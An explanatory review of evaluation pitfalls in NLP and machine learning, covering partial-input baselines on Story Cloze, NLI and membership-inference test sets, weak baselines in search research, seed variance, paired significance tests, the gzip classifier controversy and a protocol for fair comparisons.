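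In a partial-input test, researchers remove part of every item, train a new classifier on what remains, and compare its accuracy on unseen items with chance or with that of a program that always gives the most common label. Linear classifiers suit this test because their limits are clear. If a classifier's only features are the words of one sentence, it can't use information from another, and its weights show which words it relied on.

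### Choosing an ending without the story

The Story Cloze Test gives a program the first four sentences of a short story and two possible endings, one of which makes sense. In one story, John acts silly to impress a woman at work and admits he wants her to like him. In the right ending she gives him a second chance, and the wrong one is "John was happy about being rejected." Nasrin Mostafazadeh and colleagues, who introduced the test in *A Corpus and Evaluation Framework for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (2016), wrote that any model that does well on it shows "some level of deeper story understanding".

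They had reason to think so. The same crowd worker wrote both endings to each story, so differences between writers couldn't reveal the right one. Each ending had to sound sensible by itself, and other workers checked the finished stories. People scored 100%. The best of the first baselines, a neural network, scored 58.5%, compared with 50% for chance.

Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, trained a logistic regression classifier on story endings without the stories. Its features were the length of an ending, its four-character sequences, and its sequences of one to five words, with each noun, verb, adjective and adverb replaced by a part-of-speech tag. The classifier was right 64.5% of the time when it judged endings one at a time, and 72.4% of the time on the actual test, where it only had to pick the more likely of two endings.

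People evidently write differently when asked to write something that doesn't fit. Wrong endings more often started with a name and finished with a noun, while right endings more often contained "and" or finished with a past-tense verb.

Schwartz and colleagues then tested how much the story itself helped. They trained a recurrent network to predict the next word in about 100,000 stories, and chose whichever ending the network rated more probable after the first four sentences. This method scored only 55%. Some endings are probable after almost any story, so they divided each ending's probability by its probability without the story, which raised the score to 67.7%. With both probabilities and their ratio as extra features, the linear classifier reached 75.2%, just above the previous best of 74.7%. Most of that score came from style, since the story added only 2.8 points.

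Working at the same time, Zheng Cai and colleagues trained a neural network on the endings alone, and it scored 72.5%. The linear classifier's result therefore doesn't show that linear classifiers are better at the task.

In *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*, Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018) tried to repair the dataset by having workers edit the real last sentence of a story until the story stopped making sense. Workers could change the sentence's length by no more than three words, had to leave a sensible sentence, and couldn't just add "not". The table shows accuracy on the old and new versions, and later results from *Discriminative Sentence Modeling for Story Ending Prediction* (2019).

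| System | Input | Original test | Revised test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on style | Endings | 71.5 | 64.4 |
| Best system in early 2018 | Story and endings | 77.6 | 60.8 |
| Word-vector baseline | Story and endings | 53.9 | 59.4 |
| Network with BERT | Endings | 80.6 | 69.1 |
| Network with BERT | Story and endings | 90.1 | 82.0 |

The best system in early 2018 was also a linear model, with features for sequences of events, sentiment and topic. On the revised test it scored below a classifier that had no access to the story. Sharma and colleagues conclude that it had relied on the style of the endings. They are probably right, because the new test wasn't harder for the word-vector baseline.

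The repair was only partial, since logistic regression still scored 64.4% from the endings alone. BERT later reached 69.1%, so the new endings contained cues that the simpler classifier had missed. But BERT also gained more from the story. On the original test, adding the story raised a similar network without BERT from 75.9% to 77.8%, a gain of 1.9 points. With BERT, the story added 9.5 points on the original test and 12.9 on the revised one.

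### Judging a statement without its premise

In natural language inference, a program gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis must be true given the premise (entailment), can't be true (contradiction), or might be true (neutral). For SNLI, a large dataset for this task, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Their instructions included the example caption "Two dogs are running through a field". The entailed hypothesis was "There are animals outdoors", the neutral one had puppies running "to catch a stick", and the contradiction had the pets sitting on a couch.

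In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained fastText on the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% of SNLI right, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. Logistic regression on word and character n-grams did about as well. On MultiNLI, which has more varied texts, fastText scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

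The workers had taken shortcuts. To write something true, they replaced specific words with general ones such as "animal" and "outdoors". They often made a hypothesis neutral by adding a purpose or a cause, and contradicted a caption by using "nobody" or saying that someone was asleep. The example in the instructions contains several of these shortcuts, so it may have suggested them.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the hypothesis-only test on ten datasets with a recurrent network. On six of them, the network was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. The table shows its accuracy on some of the ten datasets, alongside the best published score for a model that used both sentences.

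| Dataset | Most common label | Hypothesis only | Best with both sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 69.0 | 89.3 |
| MultiNLI (development set) | 35.5 | 55.5 | 80.6 |
| SPR (properties of semantic roles) | 65.4 | 86.6 | 80.6 |
| SciTail (school science) | 60.0 | 66.6 | 77.3 |
| SICK (edited captions) | 56.9 | 56.9 | 84.6 |
| DPR (what a pronoun refers to) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 49.5 |

On SPR, the network that didn't see the premise beat every published result from models that did. On SNLI, it scored only two points higher than fastText, which suggests that most of the cues are individual words and short phrases.

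Replacing the crowd workers with language models doesn't remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers, including Naive Bayes on single words, also did well on hypotheses written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses worked better on another model's than on SNLI, so the models' hypotheses seem to share patterns that differ from those in SNLI.

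### Guessing what a model was trained on

Membership inference means working out whether a particular text was in a model's training data, for example to detect the use of copyrighted books. Methods for doing this are called attacks, and most use the probabilities the model assigns to the text. To evaluate an attack fairly, researchers need texts from the training data (members) and comparable texts from outside it (non-members). Few developers set aside a random sample for this, so researchers have often assembled the two groups after the model was trained.

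WikiMIA, a widely used test set, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events from 2023 onward. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to tell the two groups apart without using the language model. Their simplest rule labelled a text a member if it contained no date from 2023 or later. It identified 52.3% of the members while wrongly flagging 5% of the non-members. At the same rate of false alarms, the best published attack identified 43.2% of the members, and a classifier that used word counts identified 94.7%.

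Das and colleagues found blind methods that beat the best reported attack on all eight test sets they examined. In the table, random guessing would produce a score equal to the false-alarm rate.

| Test set | False alarms | Best attack | Blind method | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 5% | 43.2 | 94.7 | Dates and vocabulary |
| Project Gutenberg books | 1% | 18.8 | 55.1 | Format of the preface |
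| Research papers, all years against one month | 1% | 5.9 | 10.6 | Years in the citations |
| Research papers, adjacent months | 1% | 2.5 | 2.7 | New topics |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | 1% | 2.5 | 8.9 | Unusual characters |

Some of these cues survived attempts to remove them. The books in the Gutenberg set were matched by year of publication, but the website changed its standard preface between the two collections, so links ended in ".htm" in one and ".html" in the other. For the adjacent months, the cut-off fell between February and March 2023, and papers from March were about 25 times more likely to contain "GPT-4" or a phrase from the template of a conference with a March deadline. In LAION-MI, a translation program produced the non-members' captions and never output certain characters that people use.

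The margins over the attacks are less secure than the table suggests. Unlike many attacks, the blind classifiers learned from labelled members and non-members. Using only the text of the Gutenberg books, without the prefaces, the blind method found 16.6% of the members, slightly fewer than the best attack. On another set of books, BookMIA, methods were compared by AUC, which measures how well they rank members above non-members (chance is 50%). The word-count classifier had an AUC of 91.4% against 88.0% for the best attack, but only 80.3% when no author appeared in both its training and test data. The argument holds even where the blind methods lose to the attacks, because a method with no access to the model should do no better than chance. The blind methods do much better than that on most of the sets, so we can't tell how much of an attack's score on those sets comes from the model.

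Two repairs from 2026 brought the blind methods down to chance. In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used open models whose developers had published the order of the training texts. The order is random, so texts from before and after a given point in training differ only by chance. They took a copy of the model saved at that point and used the earlier texts as members and the later ones as non-members. Blind classifiers then had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505. None of the six published attacks did significantly better than chance on any of the Pythia models tested, which had up to 2.8 billion parameters. They note that another attack has worked elsewhere, but it needs much more computation because it requires training many extra models.

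Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, selected training-set members and non-members with similar quality, dates and word frequencies. A blind word-count classifier had an average AUC of 0.50, and the best attacks averaged 0.68. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the two groups, the attacks' AUCs changed by as much as 0.42.

The flawed datasets remain in use, partly because researchers have few alternatives for models with secret training data. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) includes WikiMIA for this reason and states that an updated version probably has the same problem with dates.

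### Multiple choice without the question

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, applied a partial-input test to language model benchmarks. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the right answer from the choices alone, then tested it on new items.

| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy from the choices alone |
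|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50 | 83 |
| GoldenSwag (how a text continues) | 25 | 93 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25 | 39 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 10 | 41 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10 | 34 |
| MMMU-Pro (exam questions with images) | 10 | 51 |

Two of these benchmarks are corrected versions of earlier ones. In the first version of TruthfulQA, picking the odd one out of four choices often worked, so the revised version has only two. GoldenSwag is a selection of items from the older HellaSwag, made partly to reduce this problem. Without the question, prompted models score lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the fine-tuned model scores higher (93% compared with 87%). MMLU-Pro raised the number of choices from four to ten by having GPT-4 Turbo write more wrong answers. Accuracy without the question rose slightly, although chance had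 fallen from 25% to 10%. The added answers probably have a recognisable style, as the wrong story endings did.

Chandak and colleagues recommend removing the answer choices, which also removes the cues they contain. The model writes its own answer, and a second model compares it with the correct one. This works only for questions specific enough to have one recognisable answer.

A high score without the question is harder to interpret when the model is stronger. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models only the answer choices, with no fine-tuning. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a set of school science questions. Some of the written reasoning was superficial, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out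 false statements or tried to guess the question. On ARC, when a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one in meaning 83% of the time if its answer was right and 9% of the time if its answer was wrong.

These models may therefore have been using the knowledge that the test is meant to measure. They may also have seen some of the questions in training, which Balepur and colleagues couldn't rule out. Either way, their success does not by itself show that the choices contain a flaw. Unlike a word-count classifier, GPT-5 can sometimes work out the missing question.

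Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, found a way to separate a benchmark's flaws from a model's general knowledge. They tested a language model on questions about images and videos without showing it either, then trained it on four fifths of the questions and tested it on the rest, rotating until they had tested it on every question. On VSI-Bench, which asks about the layout of rooms in videos, training raised the score from 24.7 to 42.7. The model had learned patterns specific to the benchmark. For example, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". On the multiple-choice questions of MMMU, an earlier version of MMMU-Pro, training made almost no difference (34.2 and 33.6). GPT-4o still got 52.3% of those questions right without the images, so it was probably relying on general knowledge.

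### Whether stronger models use the same cues

A partial-input test shows that a cue exists, but a model trained on the full items may not depend on it. Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into easy items, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard items, which it got wrong. One of the best networks of the time scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such networks rely heavily on the cues. But a network that used only the same cues as the classifier would get nearly all the hard items wrong, so the 72.7% score suggests that this network also made considerable use of the premise.

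Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models trained on both the premise and the hypothesis ignore the premise. They took items that a hypothesis-only model got right and rewrote the premise so that a different label became correct. The models trained on both sentences could change their predictions to match, even though the hypothesis still pointed to the old label.

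*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examines Who&When Pro, a benchmark in which a language model has to find the step that made an AI agent fail. The failures were produced by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step. Finding the error should require comparing steps, for instance, noticing that the agent calls a book ready to be placed before it has found one. Xu and Gao trained a logistic regression classifier with TF-IDF features to score each step separately. It picked the faulty step in all 311 runs of one agent, while GPT-4.1, which was given the whole run, picked it in 58.8%.

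The same runs contained a second cue. The agent's written reasoning nearly always stopped after the faulty step, so picking the last step with reasoning found the error in 310 of the 311 runs. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps without moving the error, models fine-tuned on the benchmark fell by 31 to 99 points from scores of almost 100%. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had not been fine-tuned on it, lost 4 and 9 points, so the flaw had mainly distorted the fine-tuned models' scores.

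Fixing a benchmark can also mean changing its mix of items. On AFTraj, a similar benchmark, logistic regression on single steps tied with GPT-4.1 at 50.3%. Logistic regression scored 65.7% on errors the designers had inserted, compared with 48.1% for GPT-4.1, but 20.0% on errors the agents had made themselves, compared with 54.5% for GPT-4.1. The two tied overall only because two thirds of the errors were inserted.

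### Flaws that the test can miss

A near-chance score from a partial-input classifier does not show that a dataset is free of flaws, because the cue may lie in a combination of the input's parts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built an example by adding a code letter to each sentence in SNLI. The premise gets A, C or E, the hypothesis gets B, D or F, and the two letters together determine the label.

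| | B | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **C** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **E** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each letter occurs equally often with every label, so the letter in one sentence doesn't help predict the label. A network given both sentences can use the letters to label every item correctly. A linear classifier with single words as features couldn't learn this table even if it were given both sentences, for the same reason that it can't handle "not good" and "not bad". So a simple classifier's failure is weak evidence that a dataset is sound.

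Feng and colleagues found a milder case in the real SNLI. BERT got 70.1% right from the hypothesis alone. Adding the last noun of the premise corrected 15% of its errors, raising accuracy to 74.6%. Given the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and only the word "camera" from the premise, it correctly labeled the pair a contradiction, apparently because children in captions usually smile at cameras.

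The matched test set for membership inference may have a hidden flaw of this sort. Shi and colleagues kept only non-members that shared few 13-word sequences with the training data, but did not filter the members this way. Wang and colleagues object to one-sided filtering in general because it makes the two groups differ. Texts that pass such a filter may have less common phrasing, which is harder for a language model to predict whether or not it was trained on them. This difference could easily fail to show up in word counts, so some of the attacks' AUC of 0.68 may come from the filter.

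Removing the items that a simple classifier gets right can create new cues. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction containing "no" would make the word a sign of the other two labels. They suggest balancing the cues across labels instead.

### Cues that belong to the task

A surface cue is a flaw only if the task is supposed to require something else. Spelling is a legitimate way to tell Croatian from Serbian, so the success of character n-grams in those contests isn't evidence of a flaw in the data. Nor is the success of the feature-based ranker for CNN articles, since it used both the article and the question.

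Inference tasks are less clear-cut. Poliak and colleagues accept that a model might judge some hypotheses from knowledge of the world, which is arguably part of understanding language, though not what the task was designed to test. Gururangan and colleagues make a related point about individual items. An item saying that a dog is an animal is correct, and a model should learn from it, but general words like "animal" occur too often with one label.

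Dates in membership inference can be good evidence or a flaw, depending on the question. Someone who only wants to know whether a web page was in a model's training data should check the page's date, because a page written after the data was collected can't have been included. But the same date makes the test useless for measuring how much a model reveals about its training data.

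## How comparisons are selected, tested and reported

Suppose ten research groups start from the same simple search engine, and each raises its score from 25 to 27 by adding a different idea. All ten can truthfully report an improvement, and the field will seem to be advancing quickly, even if an older engine already scored 30 and none of the new ones beats it.

In text classification, the baseline is often a linear classifier that uses only single words as features, and later papers may reprint its score for years. Conferences prefer papers that report an improvement, so a researcher who spends another week strengthening the baseline risks having nothing to publish. Some reported improvements are also due to chance. If 40 groups test methods that are no better than the baseline, about two will find a significant difference at the usual 5% level. If one of those differences favours the new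 method, it is the most likely to be published.

### The illusion of progress

David Hand (2006) argued in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* that simple classifiers achieve most of what is achievable and that further gains are small. He chose ten datasets at random, none of them for a language task. For each, he compared the best published error rate with those of a linear classifier from the 1930s and a baseline that always chose the most common class. The linear classifier achieved at least 85% of the best result's improvement over the baseline on every dataset, and more than 90% on seven.

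This way of measuring favours the simple method. On one dataset, always choosing the most common class was wrong 76% of the time, the linear classifier 8.3% and the best method 1.4%. The linear classifier therefore achieved 91% of the best method's improvement over that baseline but made nearly six times as many errors, as Hand acknowledges. On the IMDB film reviews, NBSVM similarly achieves 90% of BERT's improvement over guessing but makes twice as many errors.

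Hand's stronger point is that small differences measured in a laboratory may not hold in practice, because the data change and the class definitions are often somewhat arbitrary. He also warns that inventors know how to get the best results from their own methods, and that the more researchers use a standard dataset, the more methods will do well on it by luck. Friedman (2006) replied in *Comment* that a method can be overhyped and still be important progress. In *Rejoinder*, Hand agreed that there had been substantial advances and doubted only that they were as large in practice as people claimed.

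### Search engines that did not improve

The best evidence that weak baselines can mislead a field comes from research on search engines, where the usual measure is average precision. If a query has two relevant documents and the engine ranks them first and fourth, precision is 1/1 at the first document and 2/4 at the second, which average to 0.75. Researchers then average these scores over many queries.

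*Improvements that don't add up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) surveyed a decade of papers and found little evidence that search had improved, although dozens of the papers reported gains. A shorter paper by the same four researchers, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, counted 83 test collections across 108 papers from two leading conferences. Many of the collections were made by splitting or combining 11 standard ones, and this variety made results hard to compare. On one standard collection, a free search engine released in 2005 beat all but four of the results published after its release. Scores did rise on some tasks, such as finding key web pages on a topic.

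In *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (2018), Jimmy Lin compared the scores from two recent papers on neural search with those of a keyword system he had tuned himself. The system uses a formula called BM25, which adds up a score for each query word that a document contains, much as a linear classifier adds up its weighted features. It then adds typical words from the top results to the query and searches again, a step known as RM3.

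| Average precision | First paper | Second paper |
|---|---|---|
| Best keyword baseline in the paper | 0.287 | 0.250 |
| Best neural network in the paper | 0.297 | 0.272 |
| Lin's tuned keyword system | 0.295 | 0.299 |

The first network's lead almost disappears, and the second network falls well behind. Lin suspects that researchers spend less effort tuning baselines because a better baseline makes their own contribution look smaller.

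Lin's comparison also has a weakness, because he tried 760 settings for BM25 and 27,500 for the added words but copied the networks' scores from the papers. *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2019), which Lin co-wrote, largely answers this objection because it includes the keyword system with its default settings.

Yang and colleagues searched 11 conferences and journals for every paper from 2005 to 2018 that reported results on Robust04, a collection of news articles from a 2004 contest, and added a few from elsewhere. They examined 130 papers, 109 of which gave usable average precision scores. From each, they recorded the proposed method's best score and the baseline score.

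| | All 109 papers | The 18 neural papers |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline below the median 2004 entry | 36 | 8 |
| Best result below the median 2004 entry | 25 | 4 |
| Best result below the untuned keyword system | 65 | 12 |
| Best result above the top 2004 entry | 6 | 0 |

Scores showed no clear upward trend, and the highest, 0.369, was from 2009. Some of the papers had other aims, such as faster search, so a low score is not always a failure. But 12 of the 18 neural papers scored below an untuned keyword system, so Lin's extensive tuning can't explain the pattern.

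A gain over a weak baseline may also disappear when the baseline is strong, for example if the strong baseline already uses the same clue. Yang and colleagues tested this by using five neural models to reorder the results of the strong keyword system, combining the two scores for each document. Four of the models made no significant difference. The fifth, DRMM, raised average precision from 0.303 to 0.315 in one of two set-ups. This gain of 0.012 is about half the 0.024 that DRMM's inventors had reported over a weaker baseline, though the two experiments differed in other ways. DRMM is the model most like keyword search, since it explicitly uses how often a word occurs and how rare it is.

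### Lin's recantation

Lin withdrew his scepticism a year after his essay, in *The neural hype, justified!* (2021), which he wrote for the December 2019 issue of the same newsletter. Atsushi Keyaki (2022), introducing the article to Japanese readers, explains that BERT had changed Lin's mind.

*Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (Lin, Nogueira and Yates, 2020) describes how suddenly BERT improved search ranking. On MS MARCO, a large collection of real search queries, the best system on 2 January 2019 scored 0.281 on a measure of how near the top the first relevant passage appears. Five days later, a BERT system scored 0.359, and at least two other teams confirmed BERT's effectiveness within weeks. BERT also improved results on Robust04. On a measure of the top 20 results there, Yang and colleagues' strong keyword system scored 0.451, adding DRMM raised that to 0.472, and a BERT-based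 ranker called CEDR scored 0.538.

Lin withdrew his doubts about neural search, but his criticism of the earlier papers still stands. He and his co-authors wrote in 2020 that most neural rankers from before BERT could not beat well-tuned keyword search when training data were limited. They added that a second study had found the same with different implementations. BERT rankers were much slower than keyword search, taking 100 to 1,000 times as long per query as BM25 in measurements that Keyaki reproduces.

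### Seeds and splits

Even when the baseline is strong, a neural network's score from a single run depends partly on chance. A number called the seed determines the network's starting weights and the order of the training texts. In *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, Reimers and Gurevych (2017) reran two recurrent networks for finding names in text, one by Xuezhe Ma and Eduard Hovy and the other by Guillaume Lample and colleagues, changing only the seed. Ma and Hovy had reported that their network significantly outperformed the other.

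| Network | Published F1 | Reruns | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Hovy | 91.21 | 86 | 89.99 | 90.64 | 91.00 |
| Lample and colleagues | 90.94 | 41 | 90.19 | 90.81 | 91.14 |

Comparing the medians reverses the order, and none of the 86 reruns reached Ma and Hovy's published score. Choosing a run by its validation score doesn't solve the problem. The run of Lample's network with the highest validation score got 90.31 on the test set, while the run with the second-highest got 91.00.

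Reimers and Gurevych also trained 1,830 networks of different designs twice each, on five tagging tasks. For finding names, the two runs typically differed by 0.38 points, and one pair in twenty differed by more than 1.08. The largest gap was on a related task, where one random seed gave a score of 82.5 and another 74.3. They point out that an unlucky seed can also lead researchers to abandon a promising method.

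Zhang and Wallace (2015), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured the same effect in a comparison with linear SVMs. They used tenfold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set. They repeated this many times for the network, using the same ten parts each time, but only once for the SVM because its training isn't random. The table shows results for five of their nine datasets, given as AUC for irony and percentage accuracy for the others.

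| Dataset | SVM, n-grams | SVM, n-grams and word vectors | Network, mean | Network, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 78.24 | 79.67 | 81.24 | 80.69–81.56 |
| Types of question | 87.95 | 87.33 | 91.54 | 91.15–91.92 |
| Customer reviews | 80.21 | 81.31 | 83.92 | 82.95–84.56 |
| Phrases expressing opinions | 85.38 | 89.70 | 89.32 | 88.84–89.73 |
| Irony on Reddit | 65.74 | 66.74 | 67.07 | 65.60–69.00 |

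On seven of the nine datasets, the network's worst result beat both SVMs, so chance variation in its results can't explain its lead. On opinion phrases and irony, the SVM with word vectors scored within the network's range of results, so either model could have come out ahead in a paper that reported one run. Each figure in the range is an average over ten trained networks, so individual runs would have varied more.

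These ranges exclude chance variation from how the data are divided, which affects linear classifiers too. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the keyword system scored 0.299 when they tuned it on half of the queries and 0.303 on four fifths. That difference of 0.005 is larger than the gain from any of the four unsuccessful neural models in the second set-up.

### Testing two classifiers on the same texts

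A significance test estimates how easily chance could have produced a difference. When two classifiers label the same texts, McNemar's test uses only the texts that one gets right and the other gets wrong, because the rest don't show which classifier is better. Suppose a linear classifier and a network label 1,000 texts with these results.

| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Linear classifier right** | 800 | 50 |
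| **Linear classifier wrong** | 30 | 120 |

The linear classifier is right on 850 texts and the network on 830. If the two were equally good, each of the 80 disagreements would be like a coin toss. With b and c for the two kinds of disagreement, the test calculates

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (50 − 30)² / 80 = 5.0

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Here p is about 0.025, so equally good classifiers would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 40. An unpaired test, which treats the scores as coming from separate sets of texts, would give p = 0.22, and the difference would not be significant.

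Significance depends on the number of disagreements as well as the gap in accuracy. If the classifiers had disagreed on 240 texts, split 130 to 110, their accuracies could still be 85% and 83%, but the test statistic would be 400/240 = 1.7, which is not significant.

How large a test set must be to detect a gap between two models depends on how often exactly one of them is right. In Çöltekin and Rama's emoji experiments, that happened on 17% of the English tweets. At that rate, a gap on 1,000 texts must be about 2.6 points to be significant, and a gap of one point needs about 6,500 texts. Many of the differences in recent studies of language models are too small for their test sets. Sada and colleagues, for example, gained about four stories in 500 on AG News by adding Naive Bayes to a language model. Even if the two systems had disagreed on only those four stories, chance alone would produce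 a split that one-sided one time in eight, so the gain can't be significant.

McNemar's test applies to accuracy. For macro-F1, researchers can use a randomisation test, which swaps the two classifiers' answers on randomly chosen texts thousands of times and counts how often the resulting difference in macro-F1 is at least as large as the original one. A researcher who runs several tests also needs a stricter threshold. Yang and colleagues tested five neural models, so a simple correction would divide the 0.05 threshold by five, to 0.01. DRMM's p-value of 0.0032 is below that.

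Neither kind of test accounts for variation between random seeds. Reimers and Gurevych found a significant difference (p < 0.0001) between the best and worst runs of Ma and Hovy's network, even though both runs used the same method. A significant result for one trained network therefore doesn't show that its design is better.

### The gzip classifier

Researchers can be too generous to simple methods as well. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *"Low-Resource" Text Classification*, presented a classifier built from gzip, a common program for compressing files. Jimmy Lin was one of the authors. The idea is that two similar texts compress well together, because the second repeats parts of the first. If C(x) is the compressed length of a text, the distance between two texts is

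(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

For example, if two texts compress to 100 and 80 bytes separately and 130 bytes together, the distance between them is (130 − 80)/100 = 0.5. To label a new text, the program finds the two closest training texts and uses their label. The method seemed to beat BERT on all five datasets that were unlike BERT's pretraining data, four of them in languages such as Swahili and Kinyarwanda. Like the linear wins, it attracted attention for beating BERT, although it is not a linear classifier and has no engineered features.

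With two neighbours, the labels often disagree. Sinai (2023) credits Ken Schutte with noticing that the published code counted these ties as correct if either neighbour had the right label. A real user would not know which label was right. Suppose both neighbours are right for 60 of 100 texts, only one is right for 20, and neither is right for the other 20. The code would report 80% accuracy, but settling the ties by coin toss would give 70% on average.

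In *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification*, Opitz (2023) recalculated the scores and added a linear SVM with TF-IDF features and default settings. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Scores in the corrected column use only the nearest neighbour, which avoids ties.

| Dataset | gzip, original scoring | gzip, corrected | Linear SVM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda news | 89.1 | 83.5 | 88.9 | 83.8 |
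| Kirundi news | 90.5 | 85.8 | 89.9 | 87.9 |
| Swahili news | 92.7 | 85.0 | 89.9 | 89.7 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 68.5 | 60.7 | 85.3 | 86.8 |
| Mean of seven datasets | 82.0 | 75.4 | 87.8 | 88.1 |

After the correction, gzip scores lower than BERT on all three African-language datasets in the table. A fourth dataset, in Filipino, apparently had identical training and test texts, so its score of 99.8 was meaningless. Opitz did not rerun the fifth, Chinese news in Latin letters. Counting the words two texts share, instead of compressing the texts, gave slightly better results on average and was much faster. In one test on encyclopedia entries, gzip took almost 16 hours, word overlap about five minutes, and the trained SVM two seconds, not counting training.

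The linear SVM did well in the same setting where gzip had seemed to do well. With only five labelled texts per class, it scored 21 to 24 points higher than BERT on the three African-language datasets. Opitz copied the BERT scores from Jiang and colleagues, so better tuning might narrow that gap. Pretraining also gave BERT little advantage, because Jiang and colleagues had chosen languages missing from its pretraining data.

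Jiang and colleagues tested logistic regression with TF-IDF features on seven other datasets, and it beat gzip on four of them even under the original scoring. But they based their claim about BERT on the table for the five unusual datasets, and they left logistic regression out of that table. Readers could not tell from it that a standard linear classifier would do about as well as gzip seemed to.

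The latest version of *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?*, which covers methods published up to May 2026, finds that recent papers still largely omit linear baselines, namely SVMs and logistic regression, although both do consistently well. Many methods that represent a collection of texts as a graph, a popular line of research, score below logistic regression. Results are also hard to compare between papers. The review excludes about 35 papers because they used none of the standard datasets, ten because they split those datasets differently, and three because they didn't report the split.

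### A protocol for a fair comparison

The following procedure is one way to compare a linear classifier with a neural network using about 10,000 labelled texts. The numbers are reasonable choices rather than fixed rules.

1. Remove near-copies, check for dataset flaws with a partial-input test where the items have several parts, and lock away 2,000 texts as a test set. Give both models the same remaining texts. If the linear classifier trains on the validation texts in the end, retrain the network on them too.
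2. Choose strong opponents: a linear classifier with word and character n-grams, a fine-tuned pretrained model, and a current language model with a prompt that defines the labels. Include the score for always choosing the most common label and the best published result on the same test set, if there is one.
3. Write down the range of settings for each model before starting, and give each the same budget, in trials or in computing time. Record every trial, including rejected features and prompt wordings, and report the expected best score for smaller budgets. Adjust the thresholds for all the models or for none.
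4. Train the chosen network with at least five seeds and report every score. Redraw the line between training and validation texts three times, and repeat the search and the training each time for both models.
5. Decide in advance which measure and which comparison matter most. Then draw test texts at random, with repeats, draw one of the network's runs and one of the linear classifier's in the same way, and recalculate the gap. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the gaps shows how uncertain the result is.
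6. Test the same trained models, with the same thresholds, on texts from a later date or another source. For a language model, texts written after its training also reduce the risk that it has memorised the answers.
7. Report the cost of tuning, training and classifying a million texts, along with the hours that people spent on labelling, designing features and writing prompts.

The main objection is the computing time. If each search has 20 trials, then with five seeds and three divisions of the data, the network needs 75 training runs. One BERT run on the Supreme Court opinions took 40 minutes, so 75 would take 50 hours on a graphics card, while the SVM would need little more than an hour on an ordinary processor. Zhang and Wallace had the computing time for 100 repetitions only with their basic network, and cut this to ten for the variants. For a very large model, even five fine-tuning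 runs may take more computing time than a researcher has. A researcher with less money can still test both classifiers on the same texts, run a paired test, and tune the linear classifier properly, since these steps take very little computing time. They can also state when a result comes from a single run.

Even with equal budgets, an expert on neural networks will search better hyperparameter ranges for a network than for an SVM, which is Hand's point about inventors. Shared tasks partly solve this problem because each team enters the kind of system it knows best. In a single paper, it would help to ask someone who favours the losing method to check its settings before publication.

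Others object that new methods need time to mature, and that demanding an immediate win would stop researchers from exploring them. Armstrong and colleagues accepted that papers about new search methods would risk rejection under stricter rules, because few of these methods could compete with established systems. Lin raised the same objection in 2018 and thought it valid. He recalled that in the 1990s a new family of statistical search methods was not clearly better than BM25 at first, but gave researchers useful new ways to think about search. He answered that researchers can admit that their method loses and explain why it is still worth pursuing.

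BERT's success a few months later gives this objection some support, since a critic who had dismissed neural search for good in 2018 would have been wrong. But the decisive step was pretraining, which came from research on language rather than search, so patience with the earlier neural rankers may have contributed little.
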